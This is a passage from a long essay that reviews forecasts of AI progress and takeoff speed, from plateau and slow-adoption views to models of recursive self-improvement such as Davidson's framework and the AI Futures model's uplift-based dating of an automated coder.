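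*A Medium Scenario* has a different mechanism. It treats the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 as a one-off, which came when companies found that models do much better if they write out their reasoning before answering, an improvement that was easy to exploit. In the scenario, AI then becomes reliable and able to work for long periods, but its intelligence, meaning its ability to solve difficult and unfamiliar problems, levels off just below that of an ordinary smart person. In spring 2027 about 4% of people are still clearly smarter than the best models. The models are good enough for most office jobs, which reduces the commercial pressure to go further, but not for AI research, so they can do little to raise the limit on their own intelligence.

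In that story, hiring for new knowledge work falls by more than two-thirds by autumn 2026 and has basically stopped by the following summer. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues therefore combine a stall in AI abilities with rapid change in society, the reverse of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Someone who wants to assume an unchanged world has to argue separately for the stall and for the slow spread of AI, rather than borrowing one from each account.

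### The imitation plateau

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, suggested a reason why AI might stop near human level in particular. Kosoy's "imitation plateau" relies on a distinction from learning theory. A learning algorithm chooses among the hypotheses it can represent. Something is realizable for the algorithm if one of those hypotheses describes it correctly. Some algorithms learn well when this condition holds and badly when it doesn't. The argument then goes as follows:

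1. The world as a whole is far too complex for an AI to represent, so it is not realizable.
2. A human mind is much simpler than the world. With enough computing power, it becomes realizable.
3. An algorithm that works only in realizable cases can therefore learn to imitate a person, even if it could never learn directly how to act well in the world.
4. People do reason fairly well about a world they cannot fully represent. A good imitation of a person does the same, so the AI has this ability although nobody has worked out how to build it from scratch.
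5. The AI has no better reasoner to copy. Its owners can run it faster, remove some of the noise in its behaviour, or simulate the person on a good day, but they cannot easily take it far beyond human level.

During the plateau, large-scale automation would be under way, but AI's abilities would grow little further. The plateau would end when researchers, possibly with help from the imitations, found the missing ingredients of general intelligence. Superhuman AI might then arrive quickly.

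Speed is the main problem for this argument. A critic replied to Kosoy that imitations that run faster than people would speed up all research, including AI research, and could also write out their reasoning step by step to train better successors. The plateau would last years only if the imitations needed too much computing power for anyone to run them quickly, or if this method of improving them were very hard. Kosoy agreed that the plateau could be rather short, because training a model usually costs far more than running it, so a company that can afford the training can probably afford to run the model at high speed.

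A shortage of the right data could still prolong the near-human period, because there are far fewer good AI researchers to copy than average workers. Kosoy also thought an AI might need more examples to imitate longer stretches of coherent thought, because longer records contain more outside influences that the AI has to average out. AI might then automate many jobs made of short tasks well before it could do research.

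### What 2026 contradicted

The "Plateau" timeline has fared badly. AI companies got around the data wall, at least for now, by paying for new training material. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that hires experts to build simulated workplaces. For example, an expert might supply the documents, spreadsheets, task and success criteria for a cross-border company buyout, which an AI then practises on. Leading AI companies buy these environments by the thousand. "Plateau" correctly predicted that each field would need its own environments, but it was wrong that the cost and poor results would stop progress by late 2026.

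Investors also remain interested. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Funding could still run out later, even with a high valuation.

AI abilities also kept growing. The record 80% time horizon roughly doubled in the spring. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report shortly before its share sale and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. This justifies caution about the size of the speed-up, but it is weak evidence of a stall, since people outside Anthropic can test the models it sells.

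*A Medium Scenario* wrongly claimed that the easy gains had run out by late 2025. The ceiling it predicted for AI's intelligence is harder to judge. AI that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not seem to struggle at the frontier of research, but Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues allowed for AI to surpass everyone where someone can check the answer, and a computer can check a proof. They were also too optimistic in expecting AI to be about as reliable as people by summer 2026.

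Mathematics is a more direct problem for the imitation plateau. Kosoy's argument assumes that AI gets its ability by copying people. But in trial-and-error training, an AI improves by finding answers that pass a check, whether or not anyone has found them before, so human performance doesn't limit it. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for AI to copy. An imitation plateau remains possible for work that is hard to check, such as judging which of two business plans is better.

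Sceptics writing in 2026 mostly dispute that AI progress will accelerate, rather than predicting that it will stall. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argued in March that AI does contribute to its own development but will not cause a runaway takeoff, and still expected a year or more of rapid progress. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, took the sceptical side on the same question in September. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that even Ege Erdil, whose median estimate for full automation is 2040, expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam and control laundry-folding robots next year. A stall could still come at some higher level of ability. But a planner who assumes that abilities will stay where they are needs a new reason, because the shortages that were expected to cause a stall by now have not caused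 one.

### Why effects might still spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor start by claiming that a new technology goes through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's 2026 version has four: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. For software, the methods are language models and the products are coding agents. In early adoption, programmers learn to use the agents well. In adaptation, the industry reorganises, perhaps so thoroughly that companies write their own software instead of buying it.

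Only the first stage happens mainly in the laboratory. The 2025 essay grants that methods might improve arbitrarily fast but argues that the effects would still be slow.

Products take longer because developers have to learn from the real world, where mistakes can cause harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took over two decades because safety concerns limited how much each new version could drive. Many other tasks depend on knowledge that people in an organisation have never written down, and companies may refuse to share sensitive data with an AI developer. Much of the learning therefore has to happen separately in each industry, and sometimes in each company.

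A product also has to be reliable. In February 2026, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. Standard tests give the same 70% score to an agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and to one that has a 30% chance of failing at any task. A company can safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but someone has to check everything the second one does. Narayanan's team also measured whether agents cope with small changes in their surroundings, detect their own failures, and fail in ways that are recoverable. Over about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

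Adoption is slow because people have to change their habits, even when a product becomes available to everyone overnight. In hospitals, safety concerns add to the delay. Prospect mentions that AI systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis often fail in real use.

Adaptation is the slowest stage, and the main historical evidence for this is electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors, kept everything else the same, and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and managing workers. This took about 40 years. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has not really started, even in software.

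Until then, a very capable AI might have modest effects if it speeds up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job still takes 70% of the original time.

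The argument doesn't depend on AI performing badly in the laboratory, so the results of 2026 barely weaken it. The proofs and the longer time horizons are advances in methods, which Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for. Some of their side predictions could more easily prove wrong, such as the prediction that AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting elections, but they could be wrong about that and still be right about how slowly organisations change. However, one year's results are weak support for a theory about decades. A better test would be whether a large industry reorganises around AI within a few years.

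Narayanan's claim has also become more conditional. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. But Narayanan argued that self-improvement in a laboratory would not by itself bring about humanlike AI, an economic transformation or superintelligence. New medical treatments, for example, often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however clever their inventor. Narayanan made the broader case again in October 2026 in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

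The best objection is that AI, unlike electricity, might help to reorganise the companies that use it. It could interview staff to record their unwritten knowledge, connect old computer systems and train people. theahura suggests that companies could pay workers to be recorded doing almost any task, then train AI on the recordings, and sees no reason why this could not include managing other AIs. If so, better methods would shorten the later stages too, and the 40 years that electricity took would be a poor guide. AI could not shorten every delay this way. A trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years, and a regulator may insist that a person remain accountable. But many office tasks face neither limit, so the argument that change will take decades is much stronger for medicine than for work such as market research.

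Some effects also don't depend on wide adoption. An AI company can use its own models to speed up its research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt them, and a small group of hackers can do a lot of damage with one capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Their evidence is mainly about how technology changes ordinary work, so it gives planners much less reason to expect stability in cybersecurity, war or AI research.

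They also don't expect the world to stay the same for good. They compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, and Narayanan expects people to fundamentally reorganise work within a couple of decades. For a five-year plan about hospitals or schools, their view is close to assuming that institutions won't change, but for a 20-year plan it implies radical change.

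## The view that AI will be close to human level for many years

Some forecasters accept the trend baseline and expect AI to keep improving, but think it will spend many years in the near-human stage because it will still lack some of the abilities it would need to replace people. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends instead on slow adoption.

Much of this debate is about "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A gradual takeoff can still be short, and some of the best arguments for a gradual takeoff give little reason to expect a long one.

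### Christiano's argument from continuity

Paul Christiano set out the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). It has two premises:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

If both are true, weaker AI will have changed the world a great deal before the most powerful AI arrives, so plans for superintelligence that assume a world like today's would be mistaken.

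The first premise is true only if the worse version is easier to build and somebody builds it. Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily, in which case companies would build any version worth selling. The premise would fail if general intelligence depended on one missing idea, because AI might then go from doing little to doing almost everything once someone found that idea. The length of the gap also matters, because a slightly worse AI that came only two weeks earlier would have no time to change anything.

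The second premise requires usefulness to rise fairly smoothly with ability. An AI that can do 95% of a project may be worth nearly as much as one that can do all of it if a person can do the rest, but it may be worth very little if nobody can. The premise also requires people to put the AI to use quickly. Christiano argued that companies are slow to deploy current AI and will be quick to deploy powerful AI, so AI in between should take an intermediate time to deploy.

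Christiano made the argument testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so.

Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but it would last only a few years, and many people in the field use "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades. His recent forecasts are even shorter. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if AI companies do not slow down.

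That forecast fits awkwardly with the 2018 prediction. At 3% a year, world output grows by about 13% in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first. The prediction could still come true if regulation and construction times slowed growth for several years afterward. Even as the leading defender of gradual change, however, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

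So the continuity argument gives a reason to expect intermediate AIs that matter. It doesn't say how many years they will be around.

### Davidson's model of the interval

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tried to estimate that number. Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. The model weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, so new kinds of work that appear later do not change the endpoint. A task counts once AI could readily do it, even if most companies still use people.

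The model works roughly as follows:

1. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used to train an AI with the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice the effective compute.
2. It sets the amount needed for AI that can do every task. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson based this on estimates of how much computing it would take to train the human brain.
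3. It sets a lower amount for AI that can do 20% of tasks, and interpolates between the two. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of the report, Davidson's best guess is that the higher amount is 10,000 times the lower.
4. It forecasts how fast effective compute will grow. As AI learns more tasks, it does more of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up both. Investors also spend more as AGI gets closer.

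In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later.

To simplify, suppose effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, and AI needs *G* times as much of it to do all tasks as to do 20% of them. The interval is then log *G* / log *g* years, so it is longer when *G* is larger or *g* is smaller.

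| Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | 5-fold growth a year | 10-fold growth a year | 22-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10,000-fold | 5.7 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 8.6 years | 6 years | 4.5 years |

Davidson's two central figures, a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute and three years to cross it, imply average growth of about 22-fold a year. In the full model, growth speeds up over time. Effective compute might take two years to grow the first 100-fold and only one year for the next 100-fold, because by then AI would be doing much more of the research.

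The table also shows that a very long interval requires much slower growth in effective compute or a much larger gap. For a 10,000-fold gap to take 20 years to close, growth would have to fall to about 1.6-fold a year. If growth were fivefold a year, the gap would have to be nearly 100 trillion-fold. The gap could be much larger than Davidson guessed, since nobody has yet trained an AI that can do every task, and the last few tasks may be far harder than the rest. But Davidson's own best guess does not support a long near-human stage. If AI passed the 20% mark in 2025, it would reach 100% three years later, in 2028.

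The model's main weakness is that it measures every ability on one scale. Some abilities might require new ideas, however much computing is available, and the timing of new ideas is much harder to forecast than growth in spending.

### Fast progress over a long distance

In late 2024, Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argued in *AI is Racing Forward* that AI is advancing very fast but is still a long way from AGI. He compares it to a speedboat crossing the Pacific.

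Newman thinks people underestimate how far AI still has to go because of how they test it. Tasks that need little outside context and have a clear right answer are the easiest to test, but they are also the easiest to train an AI on, so test results overstate how much human work AI can do. Researchers rarely test AI on managing a room of eight-year-olds or sorting out an underperforming team, because it isn't yet in a position to try.

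Newman imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. The robot has never faced an opponent or played with teammates, so it may be unable to anticipate what another player will do. Because none of its events tested this ability, people might overlook the gap and expect the robot to win everything soon.

OpenAI's o1 model could sustain a long chain of reasoning, which earlier models could not. Newman attributes this to a new approach to training rather than to greater scale. More such breakthroughs may be needed, and researchers may not know which ones until current methods reach their limits.

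One reader replied that several of Newman's examples are about access rather than intelligence. With a team's emails and chat history, an AI might diagnose the team's problems quite well. This is a good answer for the struggling team, but not for Newman's example of a tightly plotted novel, which an AI can attempt without special access. Another reader agreed that untested abilities make forecasting harder, but didn't think it followed that AGI was far away. This seems right, because unknown obstacles could take two years to overcome or 20. Newman's argument is therefore a better reason for wide margins of error than for a late date.

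### Bottlenecks

Even a few missing abilities can limit how much AI speeds up a job, as in Narayanan's example of the software engineer. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI learns to do 80 hours of it instantly. The rest still takes 20 hours, so the whole job goes only five times faster. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI did its 80 hours of work ten times faster instead of instantly, the job would go about 3.6 times faster.

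People often use this to argue for a long near-human stage, but the same formula also implies that the stage could end abruptly. Automating the first 80% of the job makes it five times faster. Automating another 16% makes it five times faster again, because only four of the original 100 hours are left. If AI took over a steady share of the work each year, the job would speed up slowly at first and then very quickly.

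AI research is the most important job in this debate. In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an earlier Second Thoughts essay, Newman points out that training a leading model takes a lot of time and hardware, however clever the researchers are. A million copies of Einstein would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results. Newman didn't know whether superintelligent AI would make AI development three times as productive or a thousand times. The lower figure is more likely if each breakthrough depends on a lot of ordinary work, and the higher one is more likely if human researchers keep missing breakthroughs they could have found in existing data.

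Newman expected AI to stay modestly better than people at nearly all economically important work for years, if not decades. That period comes at or after the end of the near-human stage, but a shortage of computing power for experiments would also slow research before then.

Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and James Tillman, describes another bottleneck, which is that some of the best ideas in AI, including the transformer, help only at large scale. Suppose a data centre can do either one full-size training run or 100 runs at a hundredth of the size. If a new idea works only at full size, a million AI researchers can test it no more often than ten people can.

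All these calculations treat the slow part as fixed, but better researchers could shorten it by choosing better experiments. If they learned as much from half as many experiments, the 20 remaining hours in the example would become ten and the job would go ten times faster. Davidson thinks that neither a shortage of data nor AI that excels only in the laboratory would stop AI from rapidly improving itself.

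### Erdil's doubts about runaway self-improvement

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the most recent version of the case for a longer wait in the November debate on Patel's podcast. He disagrees with Daniel Kokotajlo mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of computing power stays fixed and the supply of real data stays roughly fixed, but AI finds ways to use both more efficiently. This produces better AI, which finds further improvements. The loop continues until AI is many orders of magnitude more efficient, and yields about ten years of progress in six months.

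Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Ten years of progress in six months is a 20-fold speed-up. By the formula for bottlenecks, that is possible only if the work AI cannot speed up accounts for no more than 5% of the time research now takes. Without the loop, AI companies would depend much more on new chips and new data, which take longer to obtain.

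Erdil's 2040 median for full automation includes the chance of a sudden explosion. Suppose the chance of an explosion before 2029 is 20%, and that an explosion would lead to full automation well before 2040. Of the 50% chance of full automation by 2040, 20 percentage points come from the explosion and 30 from everything else. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, the chance of full automation by 2040 falls to 30/80, or about 38%, and the median moves beyond 2040. A planner who assumes gradual progress should therefore use a later date than Erdil's median. But full automation may include physical work, so AI as good as top experts at cognitive tasks could come sooner.

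Kokotajlo replies that companies will probably fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress is then likely to accelerate and fairly quickly remove AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for so much data. The two therefore disagree about whether AI can take over research while it still has these weaknesses. If it can, faster research may remove them, but if they keep research slow, they could last for many years.

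Erdil used to expect a much longer wait. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (April 2025), he and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. In another discussion, described in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected transformative AI to take at least 30 to 35 years, while his colleague Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly about whether agency, the ability to pursue a goal independently, is a much harder problem than specialised skill. By November 2026, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on so much that Patel, who had expected a debate, was surprised. Even Erdil gives an intelligence explosion odds that are far too high for a planner to ignore.

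### A sudden leap

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent in the takeoff debate, accepts that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor but denies that the predecessor must have nearly as much effect. He gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, almost none are left after 10,000 generations, but if each is 1.001 times the size of the last, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Self-improvement might have a similar threshold, with AI just below it producing a little extra progress and AI just above it producing an explosion.

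A gradualist can answer that AI generations take much longer than neutron generations. If companies released a new AI every three months, and each one brought 10% more improvement than the last, the size of the improvements would take nearly two years to double. There would still be a threshold, but people would have time to notice that AI had crossed it.

Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains quite similar to ours but have had far less effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies are trying to make AI useful and would add any valuable general ability as early as they could. Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for, because a fairly small change to a brain brought a huge range of new abilities, so such changes must be possible.

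Steven Byrnes develops this into a specific forecast in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that today's language models lack and researchers have yet to discover. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of millions of similar units, has a design that must fit in a small genome, and learned farming, science and rocketry without being redesigned. An AI that worked on the same principles would work out each new job for itself, as a person does, without engineers having to adapt it.

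Byrnes's estimates of the computing and research needed are extremely low. Training such an AI to human level might take a single consumer graphics chip and a thousandth of the computing that companies used for language models in 2022. Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, which Byrnes contrasts with the millions in *AI 2027*. If so, both of Christiano's premises would fail, because the slightly worse version would exist too briefly for anyone to use it.

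The usual reply is that if such a powerful design existed, somebody would have found it by now, because it would make so much money. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but mentions a few inventions that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. Byrnes also compares the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found despite a million-dollar prize.

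AI has since helped prove the hypothesis, which weakens a different part of Byrnes's case. Byrnes expected language models to be merely useful tools in the search for the new design, much as Google is. Models that can help solve a problem that hard might contribute much more. The discovery could then be one more step in the gradual automation of AI research, though it might also come sooner. Byrnes's fallback is that it hardly matters who makes the discovery if the AI that follows is just as powerful.

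Byrnes's view allows for a long near-human stage. Byrnes guessed that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away and that language models would never reach it. On that view, AI could stay near human level for two decades and then surpass it within months. The gradualists could then be right about how long the stage lasts but wrong that there would be warning before it ends.

### Why human level might still take years to pass

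A more common objection is that human ability is an arbitrary point on the scale, so there is no reason for progress to pause there. That is true, and Newman also thinks intelligence can go well beyond the human level, though perhaps with diminishing returns on complex problems. For example, chess computers easily beat the best players, but after vast amounts of analysis they mostly choose openings people have used for decades.

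However, the near-human stage could be long even without a pause in progress, because AI passes people at different abilities in different years. If AI overtook the best mathematicians in 2026, the best managers in 2033 and the best novelists in 2040, it would be near-human for at least 14 years even if progress never slowed. This would not happen if the later abilities arrived together, either because faster research produced them all, as Kokotajlo expects, or because they all depend on one missing idea, as Byrnes expects.

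## The view that AI will pass human level within a few years

People who expect a short near-human stage think AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI. This would speed up research, which would produce better AI, and within a few years the loop would remove AI's remaining weaknesses. An early version of the argument appears in Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. In its scenario, a leading AI company goes from a few hundred researchers to the equivalent of more than 100,000 times as many, all of them AI. Algorithms were then becoming about three times as efficient each year, and the essay argues that automated researchers could achieve ten years of that progress, a 100,000-fold gain, in one year. So even this forecast assumes that 100,000 times as many researchers would make research only about ten times faster.

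### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

Better AI makes research faster, but research gets harder as researchers use up the easiest ideas. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes research *s* times as fast, and each doubling takes *h* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *h*/*s* times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and *h* is 1.5. If *s* is 2, the next four doublings take 9, 6.8, 5.1 and 3.8 months, so all five take about three years and the pace keeps rising. If *s* is 1.2, the next four take 15, 19, 23 and 29 months, and all five take about eight years. Mowshowitz warns that small changes in how fast AI progress accelerates can dramatically change when things happen. Progress would continue after a fizzle because companies could still buy more chips, but AI research would no longer drive its own acceleration.

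The AI Futures Project divides AI research into two skills, coding and research taste. Coding turns an idea into a working experiment. Research taste means choosing promising directions, picking the right experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does the coding, a shortage of computing power for experiments holds research back, and further gains in coding speed help less and less. Better taste still helps, because researchers learn more from each experiment. In the fastest simulations of the group's model, improvements in taste are usually enough to keep AI progress accelerating, even without more computing power or further gains in coding.

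AI companies could give researchers more of the computing power they now use to serve customers, an option one reader of the model asked about, but this would help only once. Doubling the researchers' supply would bring every later date forward without changing *h*/*s*, which determines whether the loop accelerates.

### Inside the AI Futures model

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025 simulates this loop inside a leading AI company. Like Davidson's model, it measures progress in effective compute, but it estimates the amount needed for full automation by extrapolating AI's test results instead of using the human brain as a reference point. In most of its simulations, more than half of the progress towards AGI comes from better software.

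The simulation has three stages:

1. **Coding.** AI does a growing share of the company's coding, which speeds up research and so raises effective compute faster. This stage ends with the automated coder, which can replace the whole coding staff.
2. **Research taste.** AI now does all the coding, but people still have better judgement about what to try. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.
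3. **Self-improvement.** AI research no longer needs people. AI goes on to become top-expert-dominating AI and then superintelligence, which the model defines as being ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

The third stage lasts only months in some simulations. In others the loop weakens, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company gets more computing power. The model also converts skill at AI research into general ability, a step that is very rough, according to the documentation. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines usually dispute this step because they expect AI to need data from other fields that faster AI research cannot supply.

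The documentation also says that only some of the inputs come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Research taste shows how much these guesses matter. In August 2026 Lifland assumed that the best researcher's taste was worth about four times the median researcher's. The model places the best researcher roughly three standard deviations above the median and multiplies the value of taste by the same factor for every further three. The taste of an AI nine standard deviations above the median would therefore be worth 4³, or 64, times the median researcher's. Nobody has seen a researcher that good, so no data can show whether 64 is too high or too low.

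The group replies that forecasters who don't use a model make the same guesses without writing them down. Its website lets anyone change the inputs, and outsiders have found mistakes this way. A critic called titotal examined the group's previous model, described in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, and found that a graph the group had shared did not show a typical run. The group apologised, dropped one of its arguments for accelerating growth and paid titotal $500. This is good evidence that the group corrects its errors, but the new model could still contain others.

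### Three ways to date the automated coder

The automated coder is the first milestone, so an error in its date shifts the dates of all the later ones. In December the model's date for it was extrapolated from METR's time horizons. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had added two methods, based on AI companies' revenue and the uplift AI gives their programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

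The main difficulty with time horizons is that nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. For the December model, Lifland chose 125 years of human work, while Kokotajlo chose three. Going from three years to 125 takes about 5.4 doublings, or about two and a half years at the 5.5 months per doubling they then assumed. That is slightly more than the gap between their median dates.

They assumed, however, that doublings would get faster, which would make the difference smaller. The AI Futures Project defends this assumption with a simple model. Suppose the quality of a person's work after *t* hours is *h*₀ + *ht*, and the quality of the AI's work is *a*₀ + *at*. The AI starts ahead because it knows so much, but it gains less from each extra hour. The person catches up when

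*t* = (*a*₀ − *h*₀) / (*h* − *a*),

which is the AI's time horizon. Let the AI start 10 points ahead, and let the person gain 1 point an hour. If the AI gains 0.90 points an hour, its horizon is 100 hours. At 0.93 it is 143 hours, at 0.96 it is 250, and at 0.99 it is 1,000. At 1.00 the person never catches up, so the horizon is infinite. Steady improvement in the AI can therefore make its time horizon grow faster and faster.

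A physicist objected in the comments that extra time brings diminishing returns to both people and machines, and that any finite machine must have a finite horizon. The physicist expected ordinary exponential growth, with AI outperforming human coders at a horizon of perhaps a month. The group agreed that the straight lines were an oversimplification, but replied that flattening curves give much the same result. It also considered exponential growth with a lower requirement reasonable, and the model has a setting for it. Informed people can therefore disagree by years about what the same time horizons imply.

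Revenue is easier to interpret, because it measures what customers will pay for. Leading AI companies' revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. Lifland and colleagues expected growth to slow soon, and chose a median of five- to sevenfold a year. They also had to guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. At sixfold growth, a tenfold difference in that guess moves the predicted date by about 15 months. Revenue also depends on things other than AI ability, such as how much computing power a company uses to serve customers and its profit on each request.

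Lifland and colleagues give uplift the most weight because they think it is easier to estimate how much uplift an automated coder would provide, and because uplift minus 1 should grow closer to exponentially than time horizons do. But uplift is hard to measure, whereas anyone with access to a model can test its time horizon.

### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. If uplift is *u* today and an automated coder gives an uplift of *U*, and if uplift minus 1 doubles every *d* months, the automated coder arrives in

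*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)) months.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with the inputs.

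| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Uplift of an automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The full model's median for the uplift of an automated coder is 32, but the simple version uses 20 because AI can complete coding tasks even if it does them less efficiently than people. Changing this number moves the date by less than four months. By contrast, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's time-horizon requirements differed 40-fold. But the starting uplift matters a great deal, and it is harder to estimate than it sounds.

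One reason to expect uplift minus 1 to grow roughly exponentially is that new technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve. If AI does a share *p* of the coding instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, uplift is 1/(1 − *p*), so uplift minus 1 is *p*/(1 − *p*). An uplift of 2 means AI does half the work, and an uplift of 20 means it does 95%. If *p* follows a logistic curve towards 100%, *p*/(1 − *p*) grows exactly exponentially. The full model instead uses a curve that would level off slightly above 100%, because if the curve only approached 100%, people would always remain better at some important coding tasks. As a result, uplift grows faster than exponentially as the automated coder gets close.

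### Where the uplift numbers come from

Kokotajlo's starting uplift of 2 is a compromise. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, while a METR experiment found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Changing the starting uplift from 4 to 1.04 moves the date in the table by more than two and a half years, so the simple model's forecast depends more on how the forecaster weighs the survey against the experiment than on any other choice.

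The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who sensed that uplift was growing more slowly.

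One objection is that people exaggerate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues reply that this would not affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown. That is right if staff overstate the gain by a constant factor. If they always report three times the true gain, reported gains of 0.25 and 3 correspond to true gains of about 0.08 and 1, still a 12-fold rise. But a forecast based on the reported gain would start too high. A forecaster who had taken the survey's figure of 4 at face value would have to expect the automated coder 1.6 doublings later, or eight months at Kokotajlo's rate. Exaggeration could also have grown, for example if staff were more excited about Mythos than about earlier models.

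Tadepalli suspects that the wording of such surveys inflates the answers. Someone who readily claims to be 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim a 1,100% increase, though the two are the same. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its latest AI instead of an older model. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply an uplift of about 1.3. Starting from 1.3 in November 2026, the simple model gives an automated coder in about May 2029, a year later than with Kokotajlo's inputs. Two differences suggest that the true uplift for coding is higher than 1.3. OpenAI's question covered research in general, and AI probably speeds up coding more than other parts of research. The question was also about the advantage over an older AI rather than over having no AI.

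### Do three methods count as three pieces of evidence?

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave almost the same date for the automated coder. The agreement struck him because he had guessed the inputs without first working out the dates they would produce, and it made him somewhat more confident.

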